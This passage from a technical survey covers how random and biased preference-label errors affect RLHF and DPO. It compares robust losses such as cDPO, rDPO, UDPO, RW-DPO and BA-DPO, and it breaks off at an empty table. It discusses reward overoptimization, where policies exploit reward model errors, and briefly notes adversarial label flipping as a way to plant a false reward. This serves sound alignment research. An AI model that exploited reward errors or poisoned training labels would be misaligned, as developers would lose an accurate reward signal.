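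This pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, is called overoptimization. It can happen without label errors, because a reward model can also be wrong if it is small or was trained on too little data. Random label flips make it worse by adding more chance errors to the reward model.

Reward models trained on pure noise can still favor long responses. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on the human-labeled HH-RLHF dataset after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 with no swaps and 0.39 with 50% swapped, where the labels contain no information. The swaps didn't favor long responses, so this preference probably came from the network itself or from chance.

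### Flipped labels in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates human labelers with language models. Its first version, a single GPT-4 prompt, agreed with the majority of human labelers about as often as another human did, but it gave misleading experimental results. Policies trained on human labels improved for a while and then got worse as optimization continued, whereas policies trained on the GPT-4 labels kept improving.

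The researchers suspected that the GPT-4 labels were too consistent. They replaced the single prompt with a pool of 13, spread over GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. Overoptimization then appeared in the simulator too. They then tested the flips and the pool separately with best-of-N selection. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with N whether the labels came from one prompt or from the pool. The flips produced most of the overoptimization, and it was strongest with both changes together. Among flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, the smallest that made the win rate decline was 25%.

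All the policies started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. The researchers trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this stage. Crowdworkers then compared the policies' answers with those of text-davinci-003. The starting model won 44% of its comparisons.

| Labels used in training | Human win rate |
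|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Pool of 13 prompts, 25% flipped | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Human labelers | 55% |

Training on the flipped labels gave no improvement. The comparison with the single prompt doesn't isolate the effect of the flips, because the pool differs from that prompt in other ways. A single human label disagreed with the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the GPT-4 prompt, yet the human labels produced the better policy. GPT-4 often disagreed with the human majority in a repeatable way, and this may have done more harm than the humans' greater inconsistency. The two policies differ by about five points, with a standard error of nearly two points on each, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

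### Reward model ensembles

Chance errors depend partly on random choices made during training, so reward models trained on the same data should disagree where those errors are large. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this disagreement can protect a policy. The researchers built on AlpacaFarm's data and used its 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. That model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers mislabeled either none or 25% of the pairs. They trained small reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, for five epochs (passes through the data). The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

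Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seed. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to their variance. They then optimized heavily against the combined score, using either 3,000 steps of PPO or best-of-N selection with N up to 12,500.

Ensembles raised the final gold reward of best-of-N selection over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with 25% of labels flipped. With flipped labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimization, because one model that badly overrates a response can raise the average. Using the lowest score or penalizing variance prevented it. The general pattern held with 35% of labels flipped.

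In PPO, the lowest-score and variance-penalty methods also needed a small KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.01 (an optimization pressure of 100), they prevented overoptimization without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model trained on the flipped labels needed a weight of 0.2 (an optimization pressure of 5), and its final performance suffered. With flipped labels, the five reward models also disagreed much more about the policy's responses from the start. Their disagreement then grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that without the variance penalty, the policy moves toward responses on which the reward models' chance errors are largest.

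An ensemble can't detect errors that all its members share. The five models learned from the same flipped labels, so they probably shared some chance errors. The method still worked in this setting because enough of the errors varied with the seed.

Later work confirms that moderate flip rates do harm. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) added 15% label noise to the training data of 1.1-billion-parameter reward models. Every training method tested reached a lower gold reward than with clean labels, though the paper's own method still performed best.

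### Why studies disagree about how much noise is tolerable

Gao and colleagues found training still worthwhile at 45% noise, and the reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* lost only four points of accuracy when a quarter of its ratings were random. In AlpacaFarm, however, flipping 25% of labels canceled the benefit of training. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

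The measured effect of random label errors depends partly on whether one measures the reward model or the policy. In Wu's experiments, swapping 10% of labels lowered the pairwise accuracy of an 86-million-parameter reward model by 0.9 points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped. The average margin was far more sensitive, halving at 16% swaps for this model and at 33% for a 2-billion-parameter one. For close calls, the shrinkage factor 1−2ε predicts halving at 25%, between the two results. Wu then used the reward models to choose among 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The more labels he had swapped, the less gold reward improved, and at 50% it did not improve at all. The reward models' own scores rose with the number of responses in every case, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

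The harm from label errors also depends on optimization pressure. In the calculation above, the harmful feature barely reduces the gain at N = 4 but eliminates it at N = 1,024. Gao and colleagues ran DPO at a moderate pressure of 2, whereas Coste and colleagues chose from as many as 12,500 responses, so a flip rate that is tolerable in one experiment may be harmful in the other.

Training length may also matter. In the first epoch, a reward model is trained on each label once, so a flipped label affects other responses only through the features they share. In later epochs, the model can memorize individual labels, including the wrong ones. Coste and colleagues trained for five epochs, which may have made their reward models more vulnerable. But Afsharrad and colleagues also trained for five epochs in their noise tests, and with fully random ratings even the training accuracy barely improved,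 so that model memorized little. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Coste and colleagues varied the number of epochs, so their results don't show how much it matters.

The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on the pairs with the smallest margins, it nearly destroyed what the reward models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Gao and colleagues found that errors on close calls do no more harm than uniform flips, but their simulated labeler is never wrong more than half the time on any pair. Wu made every label in the targeted group wrong, so his reward models could learn a reversed rule from those pairs, which models don't learn from random errors.

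### Noise in the "clean" labels

Experiments also differ in what they count as zero noise. Gao et al. and Coste et al. took their labels from a gold reward model, so their clean labels contain no errors by construction. In experiments that start from human labels, the labels may already contain errors before any noise is added.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, estimated how noisy HH-RLHF is. They trained ten reward models on it, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their margins for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had trained on the opposite label. In one such pair, the label favored a reply that only called the question tough over a full paragraph of study advice.

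A negative margin could also mean that the models missed something people cared about, so the researchers compared the labels in a separate validation set with GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the original labels in the group of pairs with the highest margins, 54% in the group with margins nearest zero, and only 16% in the lowest group. GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' preferences, such as for fuller answers, so some of the disputed labels may be correct. But the wrong labels do seem to be harmful, because new reward models trained on only the lowest-ranked 20% of the training pairs did worse than chance on the validation set.

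Estimated error rates vary widely across other preference datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applied Cleanlab, a tool that flags probable labeling errors, to common datasets and estimated error rates ranging from small to nearly 50%. The upper figures probably include many close comparisons that no labeler could settle.

Existing errors change the meaning of a reported flip rate. Robustness tests usually swap a fixed share of the labels in an existing dataset, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) and in the tests of DPO variants by Wang, Liu and colleagues. If a share ε₀ of the labels is already wrong at random and the researchers flip a further share ε, the total share of wrong labels is

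$$\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon - 2\,\varepsilon_0\,\varepsilon$$

because flipping a wrong label corrects it. With 25% of labels already wrong, adding 20% flips gives a total of 35%, and adding 40% gives 45%. Such an experiment never observes the flat part of the curve, where errors cost little.

Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 70%, and one that is right on 80% scores 65%, so a real loss of ten points looks like a loss of five. Wu's accuracy figures for HH-RLHF probably understate the harm for this reason. His best-of-N results may be affected too, because his gold standard was a reward model trained on the same dataset without swaps, and it would have learned from any errors in the original labels.

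## Training losses designed for random label errors

The experiments so far trained on flawed labels with the ordinary loss. Several researchers have changed the loss to allow for wrong labels. In what follows, *d* is the margin the model currently gives the labeled winner over the labeled loser. The ordinary loss is ℓ(*d*) = −log σ(*d*), which has the same form in DPO and in a Bradley–Terry fit. If the label is wrong, the right loss is ℓ(−*d*), the loss for the opposite label. Most of the methods below combine these two losses, and the identity ℓ(−*d*) = ℓ(*d*) + *d* makes the methods easy to compare.

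### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. He assumed that a known share ε of the labels are wrong at random, and he mixed the two losses in that proportion:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)$$

The ordinary loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps widening the margin. The mixture loss is lowest at a margin of log((1−ε)/ε), which is also the maximum observed log-odds under random flips. At larger margins, training on the mixture loss reduces the margin. This prevents the model from becoming extremely confident in any one label, including a wrong one.

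However, cDPO adds to the shrinkage that random flips cause. Its loss is the average DPO loss the model would have if a further share ε of the labels were flipped at random. In the earlier worked case, 20% flips shrank a true margin of 2.20 to 1.05. Training with cDPO at ε = 0.2 shrinks it again, to 0.59.

### Subtracting the reversed loss

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues make the same assumption about the labels but subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), uses

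$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Let *d* be the margin in the direction of the true label. With probability 1−ε the dataset holds the true label, and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε it holds the reversed label, and the loss is the same expression with *d* and −*d* exchanged. In the average, the ℓ(−*d*) terms cancel, and the coefficient of ℓ(*d*) is ((1−ε)² − ε²)/(1−2ε), which equals 1. In the worked case, rDPO recovers the true margin of 2.20 given enough labels.

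The correction makes the loss noisier. For a pair with margin *d* and flip rate ε, the variance of the loss before the division by 1−2ε is ε(1−ε)*d*², which is at most *d*²/4. The division raises the standard deviation to 0.67 times the margin at a flip rate of 0.2 and 2.4 times the margin at 0.4.

Another problem appears when the identity for ℓ(−*d*) simplifies the loss to

$$\ell(d) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,d$$

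The second term decreases without limit as the margin grows, so the loss on a single pair has no lower bound. The ordinary DPO gradient shrinks toward zero as the model comes to agree with a label, but the rDPO gradient never falls below ε/(1−2ε). That minimum is 0.13 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 2 at a rate of 0.4, while the ordinary gradient is at most 1. The same minimum applies to flipped labels, which push the margin in the wrong direction. These pushes balance only when the model must treat many similar pairs alike, because correct and flipped labels then act on the same margin. A network that can memorize individual pairs could lower the loss indefinitely by increasing every margin, so in practice rDPO relies on early stopping or regularization.

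Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the gold reward, and they kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped the labels on 40% of the 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps on this data, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels, while DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The run made only 1.6 passes through the data, so the model probably had little chance to exploit the unbounded loss.

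In a second test, on the human-labeled HH-RLHF dataset, the flip rate was unknown, so the researchers tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4. A rate of 0.1 worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting policy by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%. The best rate was well below the roughly 25% of labels in the same dataset that conflicted with reward models' scores. Either many of those labels weren't random flips, or a higher assumed flip rate made rDPO too unstable.

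### Correcting the likelihood

A third approach computes the probability of the recorded label, flips included, and minimizes its negative logarithm:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

John Copas studied this correction for logistic regression in 1988. In their 2026 paper on unbiased alignment, Wang, Liu and colleagues derive the loss −log[(e<sup>d</sup> + *a*)/(e<sup>d</sup> + 1)], with *a* = ε/(1−ε). Multiplying the fraction by 1−ε gives the probability above, so this loss differs from the corrected loss only by a constant and trains the same model. The researchers call it URM when it trains a reward model and UDPO when it trains a policy directly.

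Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call the same likelihood biased because its average over random flips is not the clean loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues call it unbiased because its minimum is in the same place as the clean loss's. Both descriptions are correct, but the location of the minimum is what matters for a model trained to convergence.

Unlike rDPO, this loss has a lower bound. It also gives almost no weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts. At a margin of −5, the DPO gradient has size 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, while the corrected gradient at ε = 0.2 has size 0.02. At that ε, the corrected gradient is largest at a margin of −0.69, so training concentrates on close pairs. The gradient always points toward the recorded winner, so the loss never reverses a label. Its maximum size is a third of DPO's at ε = 0.2 and a tenth at ε = 0.4, so the paper includes a rescaled version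 that keeps the maximum at 1.

Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that a developer needs only an upper bound on the flip rate ε, because the loss still has the right optimum if the labels are cleaner than assumed. The proof assumes that clean labels would always favor the better response. If true preferences are uncertain, overestimating ε exaggerates them. Suppose a response truly wins 75% of the time and no labels are flipped. A fit that assumes ε = 0.2 gives that response a 92% chance of winning, and it treats any true preference of 80% or more as certain. The fit still ranks responses correctly, except that it can't distinguish among the clearest wins, but the policy moves further than it should.

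In a simulation by Luo and colleagues with clean labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model, ordinary DPO estimated the reward weights with a relative error of 0.162, compared with 0.311 for the likelihood correction and 0.445 for rDPO. Their tuning procedure chose among several assumed flip rates, but assuming any flips made both corrections less accurate on clean data.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained language models on dialogue and summarization data after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the preference labels. GPT-5 then compared the trained models' responses with those of the reference policy. Averaged over the six conditions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 71% of comparisons after DPO, 71% after cDPO, 85% after rDPO and 86% after UDPO. On the summarization data with no added flips, UDPO won 86% and DPO won 72%. Errors in the original labels probably exist and could explain part of that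 gap, but a loss that changes how strongly each pair affects the policy could also improve training for other reasons.

### Treating pairs differently

The methods so far assume that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. Others use the model's margins to decide how much to trust each label, or otherwise limit the influence of suspicious pairs. Dr. DPO (2024) optimizes a conservative objective over preference distributions near the observed one, which protects against outliers without an explicit flip rate. Hölder-DPO (2025) uses a loss in which a pair's influence falls again when the model strongly favors the response labeled worse, and it can also identify likely mislabels. ROPO (2025) learns a weight for each pair and can discard a label but not reverse it.

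PLC-DPO (2026) uses a fixed formula to convert each pair's standardized margin into probabilities that the label is clean, flipped or really a tie. The training loss uses these probabilities to mix the losses for the three states. For a suspicious label, it therefore partly reverses the labeled preference, but never completely.

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) applies a similar idea within each training batch. After the first 30% of training, it mixes in the reversed loss for the few pairs whose labels conflict most with the policy's preferences, up to a fixed maximum per batch. It then limits the influence of the pairs with the highest losses. In the paper's ablation, limiting high losses helped more than mixing in the reversed loss.

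| Method | Needs the flip rate? | Can it reverse a label? |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Yes | No |
| rDPO | Yes | Only on average, across many pairs |
| URM and UDPO | An upper bound, if true preferences are certain | No, but it can ignore one |
| Dr. DPO | No | No |
| Hölder-DPO | No | No, but it can ignore one |
| ROPO | No | No, but it can discard one |
| PLC-DPO | No | Partly |
| CompassDPO | No | Partly or fully, within a budget |

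These methods replace the flip rate with other settings, such as a budget or a threshold, so a developer still has something to tune.

### Reliability weights in RW-DPO

Luo and colleagues give each pair its own reliability weight *w*, the probability that the recorded label matches the preference the labeler meant to report. Their method is called RW-DPO, and its probability for the recorded label is

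$$w\,\sigma(d) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-d)$$

At *w* = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At *w* = ½ the label carries no information, and at *w* = 0 it is treated as fully reversed. If every pair had the same weight, 1−ε, the formula would be the likelihood correction.

If each pair's weight *w* could change freely, training could discount any label that conflicts with the policy, so the method adds a penalty for lowering a weight. With *u* = −log *w*, the penalty is λ*u* − *u*²/(2*b*) until *u* reaches *b*λ, and constant after that. The slope at *u* = 0 is positive, so a pair keeps its full weight unless the policy clearly contradicts its label. Because the penalty levels off, it stays finite even when the weight of a strongly contradicted label drops to zero.

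Training starts with ordinary DPO. The method then divides the margins by a robust measure of their spread, lowers the weights of labels that the policy contradicts by more than a set cutoff, trains on the weighted data, and repeats these steps. Dividing by the spread lets the same cutoff work as margins grow during training.

The main limitation is that a single label on a close pair often can't distinguish a flip from an ordinary upset (Section 1). Luo and colleagues show that finding every flip in a dataset of *n* pairs requires margins on the order of log *n*. For the 19,852 pairs in their language-model test, log *n* is 9.9, and at that margin the worse response would win about once in 20,000 comparisons. If a fixed share of pairs have margins below some fixed value, the chance of finding exactly the right set of flips goes to zero as the dataset grows.

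RW-DPO can still find flipped labels on pairs where one response is clearly better. For a linear reward, it provably recovers the correct direction of the weights and identifies most of the flipped labels, even when a fixed share of labels are wrong. The proof requires a good starting fit and margins that grow with the size of the dataset. In a simulation where only pairs with a margin of at least 3.5 could have flipped labels, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and under 1% of the clean ones.

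The simulations with uniform flips show a smaller benefit. With flip rates from 10% to 40%, RW-DPO reduced the relative error in the weights from 0.632 to 0.381, and the likelihood correction reduced it to 0.385. But the angle between the estimated and true weights was about the same for every method, 0.37 to 0.39 radians. The corrections therefore improved only the scale of the reward, as expected with normally distributed features. A developer could also have adjusted that scale through β.

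### A fine-tuning test with random flips

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. They flipped 0% to 30% of the labels at random and trained for two epochs with three seeds, at an optimization pressure of 100. A separate reward model then compared each policy's responses on 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained by DPO on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means no loss of quality. cDPO and rDPO were given the true flip rate.

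| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO performed no worse as the flip rate rose, and both beat DPO trained on clean labels. The difference between RW-DPO and PLC-DPO is well within the variation across seeds.

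Finding the flipped labels can't explain why both RW-DPO and PLC-DPO succeeded. In this setting, RW-DPO's weights can't fall below 0.54, so it never reverses a label. A label that the policy contradicts by two units of spread still gets a weight of about 0.64. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, and between half and three quarters of the labels it flagged were correct. PLC-DPO performed just as well, although its corrections were no more likely to change a flipped label than a clean one.

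Both methods may make the policy move further from the reference policy, as a higher β would. Reducing the influence of contradicted labels lets the other margins grow, and more training did help in this experiment, where DPO on clean labels won 38% of its comparisons after one epoch and 50% after two. Training length also affected robustness. After one epoch, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 49% without flips to 32% at a flip rate of 30%, a larger drop than DPO's. The researchers suggest that the weights become useful only once the policy has learned clear margins.

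The win rates also don't match how well the methods rank held-out pairs with unflipped labels. After training with 30% flips, cDPO had the worst policy by win rate, but it ranked the better response higher 66.9% of the time, against 65.3% for DPO and 61.2% for RW-DPO. This may be because cDPO keeps its margins small, which leaves the order of the responses mostly right but changes the policy less, and the policy then wins fewer comparisons at the same β.

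### Does label smoothing help?

In the Qwen test, cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate. In a test on safety preferences, however, Liu and colleagues report that cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline caused by flipped labels. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 27,000 training pairs, and flipped up to 30% of the labels.

Their results don't show that cDPO is more robust to flipped labels than DPO. Between no flips and 30% flips, cDPO's win rate fell 2.6 points, from 45.3% to 42.7%, while DPO's fell 2.4 points, from 44.2% to 41.8%. cDPO was about one point ahead at both flip rates. On one of the two safety classifiers, cDPO had a higher share of unsafe responses than DPO at every flip rate. rDPO's win rate fell 3.6 points, more than either, although its share of unsafe responses rose less than theirs on one classifier and fell slightly on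 the other.

Changes in win rate are hard to interpret here because DPO barely improved on the starting model, which won about 40%, and so had little improvement to lose. CompassDPO dropped from 59.9% to 55.1%, and Dr. DPO from 57.4% to 52.9%. Both methods led DPO by more before any labels were flipped than at 30% flips, so resistance to flips doesn't explain their advantage here. In the Qwen test, by contrast, the lead of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO over DPO grew from 3 or 4 points without flips to about 20 points at 30%.

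Wang, Liu and colleagues also found little difference between cDPO and DPO. With the Llama model on dialogue data, both won about 85% of comparisons without added flips and 70% to 71% with 40% flips. So cDPO does little to protect a trained policy from random flips, and it may do harm when the developer doesn't raise β to make up for the weaker push. Label smoothing, which cDPO applies to DPO, may help more when training a separate reward model. In the movie-review test, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained reward models on labels with 40% flips and then optimized the policy with PPO. Label smoothing raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the rDPO correction raised it to 0.94.

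### When the errors follow a feature

All of these losses assume that errors are random, or at least that most labels on similar pairs are right. Luo and colleagues tested what happens when label flips depend on a feature. Their simulation represents each pair as a list of feature differences between responses A and B. One combination of features, which we can call length, has no effect on the true reward, but the chance of a flip rises steeply with it. A label is about seven times as likely to be flipped when A is one standard deviation longer than B as when the two are equally long.

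When the features followed a normal distribution, these length-dependent flips shrank the fitted weights but did not change their direction. Flipping a label when A is longer takes a win from A if A had won and gives it one if A had lost. With normally distributed features, length and quality are independent and A is the better response half the time, so these two effects cancel.

The researchers then used skewed features, drawn from an exponential distribution and shifted to have a mean of zero. A is no longer the better response in exactly half of the pairs, so the two effects don't cancel. The labels now have a spurious relationship with length, and DPO learns it. These are the average angles between the fitted and true weights, in radians:

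| Training | Average over all flip rates | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.645 | 1.016 |
| rDPO | 0.592 | 0.278 | 0.427 | 0.647 | 1.016 |
| RW-DPO | 0.566 | 0.242 | 0.376 | 0.625 | 1.022 |

rDPO gave no improvement in direction, because a single flip rate can rescale the preferences but can't say which pairs to trust less. RW-DPO closed only about 6% of the gap between DPO and training on true labels. It did best at 10% flips, where it closed about 28%, and by 40% it was no better than DPO.

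Even this test is easier than learning from the labels of a judge that favors long responses. Such a judge errs in one direction, picking the longer response when the shorter one should win. Normally distributed features offer no protection in this case because the errors don't cancel out.

A small example shows how the losses handle a one-sided error. Suppose the better response truly wins 60% of the time, and the longer response is the better one in half of all pairs. A judge reverses 40% of the labels that favor the shorter response and none that favor the longer one, so 20% of all labels are wrong. With plenty of labels and ε = 0.2, each loss gives the better response these chances of winning:

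| Loss | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| True preference | 60% | 60% |
| DPO | 76% | 36% |
| cDPO | 66% | 42% |
| rDPO, URM or UDPO | 93% | 27% |

A model trained with DPO prefers the longer response in both kinds of pair. rDPO and the likelihood correction make this worse because they assume that flips have weakened every preference, so they strengthen them all, including the wrong ones. cDPO looks best only because it weakens every preference. A loss that assumes a single flip rate below one half cannot move a preference from one side of 50% to the other.

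Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that their method also handles flip rates that vary from pair to pair, as long as the assumed rate is at least as high as the highest one. This works if the better response always wins under clean labels and no pair is mislabeled more than half the time, because most labels on each kind of pair are then correct. In the example, clean labels favor the better response only 60% of the time, so a 40% chance of reversal is enough to make the majority wrong. A biased judge is most likely to reverse the majority on close calls.

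Methods that weight each pair separately could do worse still. Once the first DPO fit has learned to favor length, correct labels that prefer shorter responses contradict it, so RW-DPO gives those pairs less weight. Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the flips are exactly those that make the labels follow a different set of reward weights. DPO then learns those reward weights, and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO fit, stays close to them.

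An adversary could choose label flips that have this effect. R3M (2024) defends against corrupted labels by adding a penalized correction to each pair's margin, but its guarantees hold only when the share of corrupted labels shrinks as the dataset grows. RW-DPO allows that share to stay fixed but still needs a good starting fit.

### Modeling the chance of a flip

FA-DPO, published in December 2025, more directly addresses errors that depend on a feature. It uses a logistic regression on properties such as response length and margin to estimate a separate flip rate for each pair, then corrects the likelihood with these rates. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the flip model.

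A flip model would solve the problem in the example above if it correctly included that labels favoring the shorter response are reversed 40% of the time and labels favoring the longer one never are. Undoing those reversals would recover the true 60% for both kinds of pair. A model that assigns each pair a single flip rate based on the difference in length, regardless of which response the label favored, would still only move the preferences further from 50%.

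Luo and colleagues point out that FA-DPO recovers the right answer only if its model of the flips is correct. If the judge favors a confident tone and the flip model includes only length and margin, the preference for confidence stays in the reward. Correcting for length could also remove a true preference, if people do want the longer answers. A judge that makes no errors and values length at 0.86 log-odds and quality at 0.29 would produce exactly the same labels as the judge in the example.

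A developer can't tell which of these cases they face from the labels alone, no matter how many labels there are. They need gold labels on some of the pairs, or have to decide beforehand that length shouldn't count.

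## How a judge's consistent bias enters the learned reward

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model explains why labels alone can't separate a judge's bias from a true preference. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if a response has some feature, such as being long or agreeing with the user, and 0 if it doesn't. A judge with a consistent bias θ toward that feature prefers the first response with probability

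$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \theta\,[f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_2)]\big)$$

If both responses have the feature, or neither does, the extra term is zero and the judge follows the true rewards. If only one has it, θ is added to that response's log-odds of winning. At θ = 1, the response with the feature wins 73% of the time when the two are equally good, and 62% of the time when its true reward is 0.5 lower.

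The bonus depends on each response separately, so it can be added to that response's reward. Replacing *r* with *r* + θ*f* makes the formula an ordinary Bradley–Terry model again. A fit to this judge's labels therefore recovers *r* + θ*f* exactly, and the reward tilt is the average difference in true reward between responses with and without the feature, plus θ. Uniform random flips produce log-odds that no set of rewards can reproduce, so a developer could notice them by checking how well the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels. The same check would miss a consistent bias, because the biased labels still follow a Bradley–Terry model.

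More labels don't remove the judge's bias from the learned reward. Suppose θ = 1 and the judge labels pairs that differ only in the feature. The standard error of the fitted bonus falls from about 0.23 with 100 labels to about 0.02 with 10,000, but the estimate converges on 1, when the correct value is 0.

The bias also barely changes the overall error rate. Suppose the longer response is the better one in half of all pairs. If every true margin is 0.5, an unbiased Bradley–Terry judge picks the worse response 38% of the time, and a judge with θ = 1 does so 40% of the time. If every margin is 4, the error rates are 1.8% and 2.7%. In both cases, the fitted reward gives the longer response the same undeserved bonus of 1.

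If only some of the labels carry the bias, the learned bonus shrinks but doesn't disappear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* works through this case for human raters whose choices might shift under stressful conditions. If the shifted raters move the overall probability on a pair from 0.50 to 0.53, the fitted margin rises by 0.12, even if the raters err independently. Correlation among raters affects only the precision of the estimate. For example, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, give about the same precision as 48 independent raters, but the average shift is the same. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such correlations in preference labeling.

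### What several labelers can reveal

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, built the biased-judge model into DPO. Each labeler *k* has their own bias θ<sub>*k*</sub> toward a feature that the developer declares in advance. With *d* as the policy's margin for the labeled winner, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(d + \theta_k\,[f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l)]\big)$$

Training estimates the policy and the biases together, and the developer then discards the biases. DPO still needs no separate reward model, because the bias is added to the reward and the constant for each prompt cancels as before.

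The extra term changes how much each pair affects the policy. At a margin of 0, DPO gives every label a weight of 0.5. With θ<sub>*k*</sub> = 1, a label that favors the response with the feature gets a weight of 0.27, because the bias already explains part of that choice, while a label that goes against the bias gets 0.73. The weight stays at 0.5 if the two responses don't differ in the feature.

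The paper's main theorem describes what the labels can determine. Its condition is that the labelers are connected, meaning that a chain of shared comparisons links any two of them, and that in each of these comparisons only one response has the feature. Then the best-fitting solutions all have the same form. Starting from any one of them, you can add a constant *c* to the reward of the feature and subtract *c* from every labeler's bias, and the probability of every label stays the same. (Rewards can also shift by a constant within each compared pair, as in ordinary DPO.)

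The proof compares two labelers who judged the same pair of responses, so the reward difference is the same for both. If two solutions give the same probabilities, each labeler's bias must change by an equal and opposite amount to cancel any change in that difference from one solution to the other. The two biases therefore change by the same amount, and the chain of shared comparisons extends this to all the labelers.

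Suppose two labelers judge many pairs of responses that differ only in the feature. One prefers the feature with log-odds of 1.4 and the other with log-odds of 0.6. The feature could deserve a reward of 0, with biases of 1.4 and 0.6. It could also deserve a reward of 1, with biases of 0.4 and −0.4, or a reward of 2, with biases of −0.6 and −1.4. The labels would be the same in all three cases, so they show that the first labeler's bias is 0.8 higher than the second's, but not how much reward the feature deserves.

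A policy can absorb only the part of the bias that labelers share. Each labeler's bias is the sum of the average over all labelers, which is the shared bias, and that labeler's deviation from the average. The shared bias depends only on the prompt and the response, so a policy can represent it as part of its reward. No policy can represent the deviation, because it depends on which labeler is judging, and the policy never observes that.

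With a single judge, the average bias is that judge's own bias, and the deviation from the average is zero. A policy can therefore learn all of the judge's bias, and the labels can't separate that bias from true reward. Adding more AI judges shows how much they differ from one another. But if all of them overvalue long answers by at least 0.5, comparing them doesn't reveal that shared bias, and their agreement may look like evidence that length matters.

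### Names planted in signatures

The labels don't determine how much of a shared preference is reward and how much is bias, so in BA-DPO the split depends on the training process. Training starts from the reference policy with every bias set to zero. The shared bias is a single number with its own learning rate, and in practice it absorbs the shared preference before the policy does. The policy then produces the feature about as often as the reference policy does.

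Ferrara and colleagues tested this on labels with known biases. They took about 7,200 response pairs from UltraFeedback and signed each response with a first name coded as a woman's or a man's and as Black or white. Sixty simulated labelers then chose winners using the biased-judge formula, with four labelers judging each pair. On average, the labelers had a bias of about 1 in log-odds toward woman-coded names and about the same toward Black-coded names. The reference policy chose each kind of name about equally often, so any later imbalance came from preference training.

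The researchers fully fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. The table gives the probability of each kind of name in the signature. The BA-DPO version shown uses one bias for all labelers.

| Policy | Woman-coded, 0.5B | Black-coded, 0.5B | Woman-coded, 8B | Black-coded, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
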